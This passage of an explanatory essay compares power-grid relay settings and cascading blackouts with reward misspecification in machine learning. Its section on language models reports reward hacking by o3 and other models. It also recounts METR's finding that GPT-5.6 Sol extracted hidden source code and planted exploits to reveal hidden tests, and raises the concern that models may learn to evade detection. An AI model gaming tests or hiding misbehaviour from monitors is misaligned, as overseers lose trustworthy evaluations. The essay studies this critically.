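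The analyst's skill also matters. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sponsored an investigation into using STPA in its own work. The report is favourable and suggests that STPA could simplify the guidance for digital control systems. But it adds that the participants already knew the limitations of other hazard analysis methods, which may have been a key reason they could learn STPA. When Thomas wrote his thesis in 2013, analysts were still applying STPA without a rigorous procedure, which is partly why he developed the systematic tables.

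A more rigorous analysis takes more work. Adding five yes-or-no conditions raises the number of combinations for one relay from 18 to 576, each of which needs checking twice. Cabral limited the analysis to one part of the substation's automation and still complained that it produced many long written scenarios that were difficult to manage. STPA avoids comparing every pair of devices, but analysts must instead consider many circumstances in which each action might be unsafe. Software can fill in the tables of combinations, and Thomas proposed ways to do this, but people still have to decide which conditions to include.

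Evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is limited, especially for grids. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes it as similar to fault tree analysis but able to cover a broader set of scenarios, including those without failures. However, the experiment concerns safety-critical software, not power grids. The grid studies by Cabral, by Smith and colleagues, and by Karatzas and Chassiakos show that STPA can identify plausible hazards, but not that another method would have missed them.

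The zone 3 example is even weaker evidence, because anyone who knows about 2003 will look for a relay that trips on load. A fairer test would be to give analysts a description of a grid before an incident they don't know about and see whether they find the interaction. The Virginia load loss would be a good case. A team that mapped only the utility's relays and breakers would see three ordinary attempts to reclose a line. To find the danger, the team would have to include the data centres' own controls, which belonged to other companies and which the utility had not considered part of its protection.

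## How far a relay setting resembles a badly specified reward

A protection engineer decides in advance what a relay will do at every reading. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the designer instead writes a rule for scoring results, and a computer learns by trial and error to score well. Researchers have found several ways this goes wrong. Some closely resemble what happened at Sammis, while others depend on learning and have no counterpart in a relay.

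### Reward, policy and training

Suppose a robot has to cross a field to reach a target. It gets a numerical reward for each state it enters, such as +1 for reaching the target and −0.2 for standing on grass. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. Training involves running the robot many times, usually in simulation, and adjusting the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward over a run.

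The written reward is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical analysis, assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. In its model, the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the controller achieved it.

A relay setting prescribes an action for each reading and doesn't score the outcome, so in reinforcement learning terms it is a policy rather than a reward. The engineer who chose the setting did the equivalent of training by comparing possible settings against a list of faults to clear and loads to tolerate. That list, with the importance the engineer gave to each case, is the closest thing a relay has to a reward. If the list leaves something out, the setting that does best on it can still harm the grid.

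### Four problems of learned controllers

An omitted side effect is harm to something that the designer left out of the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight through it.

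A relay setting takes no account of the load on other lines. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes almost the same problem in traffic. A city that measures speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets, just as a trip relieves one line by loading others. The paper calls this a misspecification of scope. It also describes proxies that give the right quantities the wrong weights, as an engineer does when underestimating the harm of a needless trip. Other proxies in the paper replace one quantity with another, as a distance relay does when it treats low impedance as a sign of a fault.

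A learned controller may also fail in conditions that its training didn't include. The robot's terrain classifier was trained only on grass, dirt and targets, so it gives lava a meaningless label, and the reward based on that label is arbitrary. A relay setting can likewise fail at low voltage and heavy load. Unlike the classifier, the relay still divides voltage by current accurately, but the engineer was wrong to assume that a low ratio lasting a second or more always means a fault. An engineer can calculate the conditions in which that assumption will fail.

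Specification gaming is a poorer match. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and uses "reward hacking" for cases that exploit the reward or the way it is measured. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game learned to circle in one place collecting points instead of finishing the race. The relay at Sammis might fit the definition of specification gaming, since it followed its setting and defeated its purpose. But the boat's behaviour came from training that tried many ways of steering and kept one that scored well, whereas a relay compares no alternatives and gains nothing from a trip. People, rather than the relay, can game the rules around it, for instance by classing a doubtful trip as correct to keep the misoperation rate low.

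The fourth problem, goal misgeneralization, can occur even when the reward is right. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When the coin was moved, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result and a remedy. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find them anywhere.

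One can tell a bad reward from a policy that learned the wrong goal by checking whether the written objective rewards the bad outcome. In CoinRun, the agent earns nothing for running past the coin, so the reward was right and the policy had learned something else. At Sammis, the relay was set to trip at the reading it measured, so the fault lay in what the engineers wrote. They could read the relay's rule from its settings, without a test like moving the coin to find out what the policy had learned.

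### A written objective as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and should trust it only for the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β·V)

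where V is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β is higher for a more competent designer. Inverse reward design uses this relation backwards, to infer the true reward from the written one.

The same reasoning applies to a relay. Suppose an engineer can write one of two rules. The plain rule trips on any reading that stays inside the circle until the timer runs out. The restrained rule does the same, except that it doesn't trip during an overload. An outsider doesn't know whether the engineer wanted a trip on overload and gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance. If none of the studied cases was an overload, the two rules behave identically in all of them, so V is the same for both and the engineer is equally likely to write either one, whatever the intent. Finding the plain rule in the relay therefore leaves the outsider's estimate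 at 50 per cent.

Now suppose the studies did include an overload, handling it as intended is worth 1, and β is 3. An engineer who wanted the trip writes the plain rule with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95 per cent, and one who didn't want it writes the same rule 5 per cent of the time. Finding the plain rule now makes it 95 per cent likely that the engineer intended the trip. A reviewer who asks whether a relay operated "as intended" therefore needs the list of studied cases as well as the setting.

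Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Their robot inferred a range of true rewards that could explain the written one, then chose the path that did best under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward literally, even when the designer had given it no way to identify lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier labelled each square first, because it labelled some of the lava as "target".

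They acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. This kind of caution would be a worse problem for a relay, which has no path around the danger. It can only trip or wait, and either choice may be disastrous. If the penalty is 1,000 for a missed fault and 100 for a needless trip, planning for the worst case means tripping on every ambiguous reading, as the zone 3 relays did in 2003.

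The researchers also suggest that the robot ask its designer. A relay has only a second or two to act, so an engineer has to answer beforehand. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes new environments to the designer while the reward is still being revised, and treats each version as reliable only for the environments considered so far. A similar program for protection could show an engineer the combinations of load, voltage and line outages at which a proposed setting would trip a healthy line. The load margin that NERC recommended after the 2003 blackout gives every engineer one such case to check.

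### When optimizing an incomplete objective must do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when leaving something out of an objective is certain to do harm. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system values the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these four quantities can total no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designer chooses revenue plus engagement as the system's objective.

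The table follows one possible course, with illustrative numbers.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does good because it raises quantities that were low. After the second row, every further gain in its objective does more harm than good. Someone who stopped watching at the second row would have concluded that the objective was a good one.

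In this version the omitted quantities cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor the loss has no limit, so optimization eventually takes total value below any given level. The result holds for any fixed objective that rises with the quantities it includes and omits at least one other, provided three conditions are met. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which they state precisely as a requirement that certain sets of states be compact. Second, at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall low enough. Third, the system must keep optimizing until its objective approaches the highest attainable value.

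A relay does not meet the theorem's last condition, complete optimization. It opens a breaker once and doesn't keep moving load onto other lines to improve its own reading. The 2003 cascade took many steps to bring the grid to a terrible state, but those steps did not increase any common objective. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a relay with an incomplete rule will eventually cause a disaster. Whether it does depends on how often the grid enters conditions that the engineer left out. Companies come closer to the model. A utility that cut costs every year, with no entry in its accounts for spare capacity, would be steadily optimizing an incomplete objective.

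Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything its objective leaves out, but this can't work for a relay, since opening a loaded line always changes the flow elsewhere. The other is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the time between revisions. Engineers revise relay settings over months or years, whereas thirteen lines tripped in under five minutes after Sammis-Star.

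### The 2022 experiments on misspecified rewards

Researchers had described many single cases of reward hacking before Pan and colleagues studied it systematically. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each wrong in a known way, for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on the proxies, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and then scored the policies on the true reward.

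In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became larger. In four of those five, it dropped abruptly at a certain size, when the policy switched to different behaviour. In the clearest example, a policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller policies let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

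Stopping one car can raise the average speed while lengthening the average commute, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 cars each travel 2 kilometres, all at 20 metres per second if one of them merges. If that car stops instead, the other 19 can drive at 22 metres per second, which raises the average speed to 20.9. But if the stopped car's trip ends up taking 1,000 seconds, the average commute rises from 100 seconds to about 136.

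In most cases the proxy rewards correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even for policies that exploited them. Low impedance and faults also go together on ordinary days, so in both fields a good record under familiar conditions is weak evidence that there is no harmful gap between the proxy and the goal. The causes of failure differ, though, because a larger policy finds behaviour that a smaller one missed, whereas a more accurate relay only trips closer to its set impedance.

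Some of the five cases are less convincing than others. In the insulin simulation, larger policies lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the experimenters measured the true reward by the patient's costs. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. A patient willing to pay more for lower risk might prefer the larger policy.

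Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. One detector reached 88.9 per cent on a traffic task but 45.2 per cent on the pandemic task. Another reached 88.1 per cent on the pandemic task but 57.1 per cent on a different traffic task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but no detector did well on every task.

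### Language models that game their tests

Those policies were small networks trained on a single task. More recent experiments test language models that write code and use software. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* lists several reports, including one of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 during an evaluation and one of similar behaviour by o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 in a chess experiment.

A model may earn a high reward while neglecting safety, even without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid games from 2017 in which the player receives a visible reward and is also given a hidden safety score. Leading models earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden score. The paper concludes that such behaviour is a structural consequence of optimizing proxies with capable models. That may go too far, because a model can also score badly on a hidden objective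 by failing to guess what it is. The paper also notes the reverse error, in which a model looks safe only because it has misunderstood the game.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers planted four types of loophole in 21 text games so they could verify when a model used one. A model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behavior in another, and results varied even between loopholes of the same type. Passing one such test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass another.

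An evaluation in June 2026 shows how much gaming can distort a measurement. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

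| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although all come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other evidence, it judged that the model was not significantly more capable than its best rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

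The misoperation rate has a similar weakness, because it depends on how owners classify disputed trips. But a relay doesn't produce disputed trips to improve the rate, whereas the model in the software tests could exploit the scoring rule.

### Reading a rule and testing a policy

An engineer can find a relay's whole trip region from its setting. A simple distance relay responds to voltage, current and the angle between them, so a coarse check of 100 values for each takes only a million calculations. In the traffic simulation, the policy received six numbers for each car it controlled: the position and speed of that car and of the cars ahead and behind. Checking 100 values for each number would take a trillion calculations for one car. A language model has far more possible inputs, and no short formula summarizes what it will do with them.

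Replaying an event is also more informative for a relay than for a language model. If an engineer feeds the recorded currents and voltages from Sammis-Star into a relay with a new setting and it doesn't trip, it won't trip on the same readings in the field. A language model may behave differently when its input suggests a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported it, but would worry if later models showed much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean test result could then mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, an ambiguity that doesn't arise in bench tests of a relay.

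Repairs to a relay setting also last longer than repairs to a reward, because a relay does not adapt when an engineer shortens its reach. If a designer closes one gap in a reward and resumes training, the new policy may exploit another. Pan and colleagues warn that even if designers train with a detector of bad behaviour, the policy will learn to evade it unless the detector can withstand being optimised against.

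One disadvantage of a relay is that it can generalize no better than the rule its engineers gave it. The CoinRun agent, trained with coins scattered over a fifth of the level, learned to find them everywhere else, though nobody wrote a rule for those places.

### Grids and accident theory in writing about AI

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI directly with power grids, where a power cut can disable the internet and so cause further power cuts. They argue that failures may also spread through AI systems because companies build many products on the same few models. A small defect in one model can then appear in every product built on it. For example, models that misbehave by writing insecure code also tend to give malicious advice in unrelated conversations. The closest parallel on a grid is the British generators that shared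 a threshold, so one signal could disconnect hundreds of megawatts. Kolt and colleagues say such cascades could happen in AI and perhaps already do, but they have no count comparable to the British one.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also uses a power grid as an example and cites the 2003 blackout in Italy, where a power failure spread into the communication system the grid depended on. Its main scenario is an attack or disturbance that breaks down coordination among AI agents. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) worry about fragile software failing inside power plants and other critical systems. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither is about a component that does exactly what its designer wrote.

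Writers who follow Leveson make arguments closer to the relay case. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI her principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses the same principle to criticize the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that, it says, treats safety as the reliability of a model's outputs. The paper adds that a well-designed system can stay safe even if some outputs are unreliable.

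Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the criticism to alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their designers want. They argue that alignment, benchmarks and filters improve components but can't by themselves establish that the whole system is safe. One of their examples is a model that allocated extra health care in the United States, using past spending as a proxy for how ill people were. Black patients spent far less for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been concerned about bias. Like the engineers who used low impedance as a sign of a fault, the developers chose a measurement without recognizing when it would mislead them.

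The Sammis relay supports the claim that a component can meet its specification and still make the system less safe. But that claim doesn't make work on learned components less important. An analyst using STPA to list a relay's unsafe actions knows that the relay has only one action. A model that looks for hidden test answers may take actions nobody listed, including actions against safeguards in the rest of the system. Kroll and colleagues say that surprising behaviour is familiar from ordinary software and is not evidence of new capabilities. That is fair for bugs, but less so for a search that finds the weak point in a scoring rule. They also say they don't dismiss technical work, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

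Researchers have applied Perrow's theory to AI in stronger and weaker forms. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a larger role makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) takes up the reply to Perrow from high-reliability research and concludes that in risky applications, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization.

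*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is more careful about what Perrow claimed, and keeps his distinction between normal accidents and disasters that he blamed on managers, such as Chernobyl. Kroll and colleagues also draw on Perrow, but they use Chernobyl as their main example of harmful interaction between components that worked as designed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts Perrow's account as a starting point, but says that applying it to a particular AI deployment requires describing the relevant interactions. In the Virginia load loss, the relevant interaction was that the utility's reclosing rule triggered the data centres' counting rule. Someone who calls an AI deployment complex and tightly coupled still has to find the equivalent pair of rules, and if one of the parts is a learned policy, its rule may not be written down.

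## Making a local rule serve the whole grid

A relay that acts alone can still serve the whole grid if whatever is better by its own standard is also better for the grid. Wolpert and Tumer (2011) state this condition precisely in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. They were designing software for routers in a data network, but the condition applies to any system whose parts act separately.

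### When a local score agrees with the system's

Let z describe what every part of a system does, let G(z) be the score of the whole system, and let g_i(z) be the score by which engineers judge part i. The scores agree if, for each part taken singly,

g_i(z′) > g_i(z) exactly when G(z′) > G(z)

where z′ differs from z only in part i's action and its consequences. Wolpert and Tumer call a system that meets this condition factored.

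Engineers can use a score to judge a relay's setting, even though the relay doesn't pursue one. Suppose they give a relay +1 for disconnecting an overloaded line and 0 for leaving it in service. In the earlier three-line example, one line is lost and the other two carry 120 megawatts each. The city keeps 210 megawatts if both relays wait while an automatic device disconnects some customers, but it loses all power if either relay trips. Tripping therefore scores higher than waiting but leaves the city with 210 megawatts less, which breaks the condition.

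During a short circuit, a relay's local objective usually agrees with the grid's. Hines and Talukdar (2007), in *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents*, give the example of a relay that clears a lightning fault and quickly restores the line, which protects the equipment and keeps customers supplied. In a cascade, protecting equipment conflicts with keeping customers supplied, and a device with incomplete information may make "locally correct decisions, which can be globally wrong".

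Dividing the system's score among its parts doesn't guarantee that local and system goals agree either. In one of Wolpert and Tumer's examples, two routers have one packet each to send, and the system's cost is the sum of their costs. Sending x packets over a shared link costs x³ in total, while each router also has a private link that costs 2 per packet. Each router chooses the shared link on the assumption that no other router will use it, which would make its cost 1. Because both use it, the total cost is 8. The total would have been 4 if both had used their private links, or 3 if only one had used the shared link. Each router's attempt to reduce its own cost therefore raises the system's.

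Engineers could judge every relay by the score of the whole grid, which meets the condition automatically. But in a large grid, one relay's effect is hard to detect among everything else that happens. Suppose the supply to customers varies between emergencies with a standard deviation of 2,000 megawatts, for reasons unrelated to the relay. Detecting a difference of 210 megawatts between tripping and waiting, at two standard errors, would take about 730 emergencies with each action, and a backup relay will never trip that often.

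### The difference reward

The difference reward removes much of this noise. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z₋ᵢ is the same situation without part i's contribution. The second term doesn't depend on what part i does. If part i changes its action, D_i therefore changes by exactly as much as G, so the two scores agree.

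For a relay, "without its contribution" can mean that it waits. In the three-line example, a trip then scores 0 − 210 = −210 and waiting scores 0. If engineers used tripping as the default instead, a trip would score 0 and waiting +210, so waiting would still score higher. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that the condition holds for any fixed default.

The calculation must also remove whatever the action caused. Suppose one relay's trip overloads the other line, whose relay then trips too. If an engineer deletes only the first trip from the record, the second line is still out and the first can't carry the load alone. The first trip would then score 0, as though it had done no harm. Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by setting everything the action could affect to a default value.

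A harder case arises when both relays trip at the same moment, as they would if they had identical settings.

| | Other relay waits | Other relay trips |
|---|---|---|
| This relay waits | 210 MW supplied | 0 MW |
| This relay trips | 0 MW | 0 MW |

If either relay trips, whether the other also trips makes no difference, so each trip scores 0. An investigator who examined the trips one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they caused the loss of 210 megawatts.

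*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes giving a common score to parts with nearly the same effects. Both relays would then score −210. But raising only one relay's threshold from 110 to 125 megawatts wouldn't help, because the other would still trip at 120 and leave the last line with the whole load. Engineers would have to raise both. When the lines belong to different companies, as they did in Ohio and Michigan, neither owner can fix the problem alone.

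To compute the difference reward for a trip, a relay would need to know the flow on every line that might pick up its load, the settings of the relays on those lines, whether there was a real fault, and whether anyone was about to disconnect customers. A measurement from 1,000 kilometres away could arrive over optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds, so distance isn't the main obstacle. But the relay would also have to work out what would follow from tripping and from waiting. A detailed simulation of one cascade on a small test grid took about 5 seconds on a desktop computer in 2014, while breakers can clear a fault in 33 milliseconds. The relay also couldn't measure what an operator will decide in the next minute.

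Engineers can do this calculation before an emergency and build the result into the settings, or they can make the relay wait while something with more information acts. Each of the four repairs below uses one or both approaches.

### Checking settings in a simulation of the whole grid

An engineer can test proposed settings in a model of the whole grid by removing some lines and seeing what trips. Matthews and colleagues built such a model with small random changes in demand. In one run on a test network of 453 lines, they removed a critical line and set low trip thresholds. Nothing tripped for 164 seconds, but then a random fluctuation disconnected one line and the whole network soon failed.

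A line can trip while the grid is moving from one stable state to another, even if its load is acceptable in both states. A study that checks only the flows after the grid has settled would miss such a trip.

The relays in their model are simpler than the one at Sammis. A line trips when a quantity they call line energy exceeds a limit. For a line without resistance, line energy depends only on the current, so low voltage alone would not bring the line closer to tripping. To look for load encroachment, an engineer would have to add the real relay's trip zone to the model.

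The number of cases is a bigger difficulty. A grid with 186 lines has about 1.06 million combinations of three lines out of service. At 5 seconds each, simulating them all would take about two months on one computer, and the engineer would have to repeat this for other load levels and settings. More computers would help, but Guo, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Less is More*, say the industry mostly studies a small set of the most likely initial failures and often revises the set after a blackout.

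This repair needs no communication during the emergency. It leads to missed faults only if engineers respond to the results by shortening a relay's reach. The results go out of date when any neighbouring company changes a relay.

### Blocking relays on critical links

Blocking means stopping a relay from tripping under certain conditions. Qi, Sun and Mei (2014), in *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures*, looked for the places where this would do the most good. They simulated 41,000 cascades on the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines. For each pair of lines, they estimated the probability that the failure of line i causes the failure of line j:

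b_ij = (failures of line j attributed to line i) / (failures of line i)

When several lines had failed in one step of a cascade, the researchers attributed each failure in the next step to whichever of those lines had most often preceded it across all the cascades. This method could mistake a common cause for one line's influence on another, but it gives a manageable list of links. Only 419 of the 34,410 possible ordered pairs of lines had a link. The researchers weighted each link by the number of failures expected to spread through it, and 16 links accounted for 88 per cent of the total weight.

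Their scheme blocks the relay on line j after line i trips. To estimate its effect, they reduced the probabilities on the chosen links by 90 per cent and measured how many further failures each failure caused on average.

| Links weakened | Further failures per failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.402 |
| 16 chosen at random | 0.391 |
| The 16 most important | 0.097 |

A more detailed simulation of the last case gave 0.094. If each failure causes λ others on average, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − λ) failures in all. Blocking the relays on the 16 most important links would therefore reduce the total from about 1.67 to 1.11, removing 84 per cent of the failures that follow the first.

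This result depends on the assumption that zone 3 relays cause 90 per cent of the trips on overloaded lines. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that lines also fail for other reasons, such as contact with trees. If relays caused only half of these trips, blocking would still help, but much less. A rough scaling by the weight of the links gives about 0.23 further failures per failure in that case. The same scaling gives 0.08 for the 90 per cent case, so it is somewhat optimistic.

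After keeping a relay from tripping, the detailed simulation also adjusts generation and, if necessary, disconnects customers to remove the overload. FirstEnergy's operators did neither in 2003. The simulated benefit therefore comes from both blocking the trip and responding competently afterward.

Qi and colleagues did not estimate how many real faults a blocked relay would miss. Suppose a line needs its backup once in 50 years, and the scheme blocks that backup for half an hour. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of needing the backup in that half hour would be about 1 in 876,000. But heavily loaded lines sag and storms damage several lines at once, so suppose the real chance is 100 times higher, or 1 in 8,760. If the unblocked relay would have a 10 per cent chance of tripping needlessly, blocking is worthwhile unless a missed fault does more than about 880 times as much harm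 as a needless trip. These invented figures show why a brief block in a known emergency can be much safer than removing zone 3 permanently.

Blocking also depends on communication, since the relay on line j needs a signal that line i has tripped. Some of the important pairs were far apart on the test grid. If the signal doesn't arrive, the relay follows its usual setting. A false signal would be more dangerous because it could remove backup when no emergency existed.

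### Substations that share their goals

In *Reciprocally altruistic agents for the mitigation of cascading failures in power grids*, Hines and Talukdar (2009) proposed putting a software controller, or agent, at every substation. The relays stay in place, and the agents try to remove an overload before a relay trips, by disconnecting some customers or adjusting generators.

Each agent has a model of the whole network. It exchanges measurements with nearby agents at least once a second and assumes normal conditions wherever it has no recent data. It then looks for the actions that minimize the cost of the measures taken plus a penalty for overloads and low voltages, at its own substation and at its neighbours'. Agents that need to take significant action exchange further information before the deadline.

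If every agent on a grid of 300 substations sent its information to every other agent, each round would require 300 × 299 = 89,700 messages. If each agent sent it only to ten neighbours, a round would require 3,000. Sharing goals with neighbours is thus a compromise between judging an agent by its own substation and judging it by the whole grid.

Hines and Talukdar tested the agents on the IEEE 300-bus system in 100 cases, each starting with 4 to 15 lines out of service. Without the agents, the cascades disconnected an average of 7,593 megawatts, or 32.6 per cent of demand. As the agents shared data and goals over a larger neighbourhood, the average blackout shrank and the results approached those of a single central controller with complete information. The agents also exchanged more data, but no more than communication technology could handle.

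In one example, the grid would have collapsed almost completely after seven lines went out. The central controller prevented this by disconnecting 100 megawatts (0.43 per cent of demand) and adjusting the voltage at generators. When it could not adjust the voltage, it had to disconnect 164 megawatts.

The agents in these simulations had more time to act than they would with a zone 3 relay. Each simulated relay tripped when the excess current, added up over time, passed a threshold. For example, a threshold of 3,000 ampere-seconds let a line run 100 amperes over its limit for 30 seconds before tripping. An agent that acts once a second would have only one or two chances to prevent a trip within a zone 3 relay's usual delay.

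Some emergencies leave more time. In their earlier paper, Hines and Talukdar note that lines in the western United States stayed overloaded for 22 seconds in the 1996 blackout before a rapid series of trips began. In Spain, the third group of plants started to disconnect less than one second after the second group.

Choosing neighbours by distance may also leave out important ones. Guo and colleagues point out that successive failures in the 1996 blackout occurred hundreds of kilometres apart. An agent could instead share goals with the substations at the other end of the links that Qi and colleagues identified, even if those substations are far away.

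### Choosing which customers to disconnect

Optimised load shedding calculates how much load to disconnect at each place, instead of disconnecting preset blocks. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Model Predictive Approach to Preventing Cascading Failures of Power Systems*, describe a central version. Synchronized measuring devices report a disturbance, a computer predicts which lines will trip next, and it then looks for the smallest change that keeps every line within its limit. The quantity to minimize is

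J = Σ W_i²·(P_i − P_i⁰)²

where P_i⁰ is the power originally supplied or consumed at place i, P_i is the new value, and W_i is a weight for the importance of that place. The problem is convex, which means that a computer can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best among its near neighbours.

Squaring the penalties affects who loses power. Suppose the city must disconnect 30 megawatts, and a district with a hospital has a weight of 3 while another district has a weight of 1. The solution with the lowest total penalty takes 27 megawatts from the ordinary district and 3 from the hospital district. With squared penalties, the first few megawatts from any district add very little to the total, so even an important district loses some power unless the designer sets a separate limit for it. Hines and Talukdar instead use a fixed penalty per megawatt, so their method takes everything from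 the customers with the lowest penalty first.

Zhai and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best solution as time goes to infinity, but not how good its answer will be after one second. They allow for delay by planning to act at a later step of the predicted cascade, but the plan will be wrong if the cascade moves faster than expected. Their model also ignores voltage and reactive power, so it could not have predicted that disconnecting customers in Spain would raise a voltage that was already too high.

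Guo and colleagues propose a scheme that disconnects customers only as a last resort. They divide the grid into areas connected without loops, switching off a few lines if necessary. Generators and controllable loads in the affected area respond first, and other areas help only if that isn't enough. In every case they studied on the IEEE 118-bus system, the scheme lost significantly less load than automatic generation control, the usual method of rebalancing supply and demand. They also prove that the scheme prevents further line failures whenever the controls make that feasible.

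The proof assumes that lines can tolerate an overload for the seconds or few minutes that the controls need. The conductors can, but a zone 3 relay may trip first. The guarantee therefore holds only if the relays do not trip during that time.

### What each repair gives up

| Repair | Missed faults | Time needed in the emergency | Communication needed in the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-grid simulation | More, if engineers shorten a relay's reach | None | None |
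| Blocking critical relays | More, while the block lasts | A fraction of a second to send the block | A signal between two lines |
| Cooperating substations | No change, if the relays keep their settings | At least a second for each decision | Constant exchange with neighbours |
| Optimised load shedding | No change, if the relays keep their settings | Time to measure, calculate and disconnect | Wide-area measurements for the central version |

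The repairs work better together. Blocking a relay doesn't reduce the load, but it gains time for load shedding, which may otherwise come too late, after the relay has tripped. Loadability rules, and proposals to make relays less likely to trip when the grid is under stress, can also gain some time without any new communication between lines.

When Hines and Talukdar wrote in 2009, utilities made limited use of preset emergency schemes, which respond to specific conditions with fixed actions. Few made wide use of central schemes that adapt to the situation, and Hines and Talukdar suggest that communication delays may be one reason. The results for blocking, cooperating substations and both load-shedding schemes come from simulated test grids.

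### Training a controller on the grid's score

A learned controller could decide when a relay trips, adjust voltage, disconnect customers or switch lines. Training it in simulation solves part of the difference reward's information problem, because the simulator can run the same event with and without the trip and subtract the results. Once trained, the controller would need only its local measurements.

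Wolpert and Tumer trained routers on a version of the difference reward in a simulated data network. The system's objective was to minimize the total cost of all traffic. Each router found the past situation most similar to its current load and chose the action with the best estimated score in that situation. The cost per packet was up to 32 per cent higher with the baseline, ideal shortest-path routing, than with the learned routers, even though the learned routers had to estimate costs that the shortest-path routers knew.

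That is good evidence for the reward but weak evidence for using it on a grid. A router can try many paths, recover from a bad choice, and control where its packets go. A relay can only disconnect its line, and it can't control where the power flows instead.

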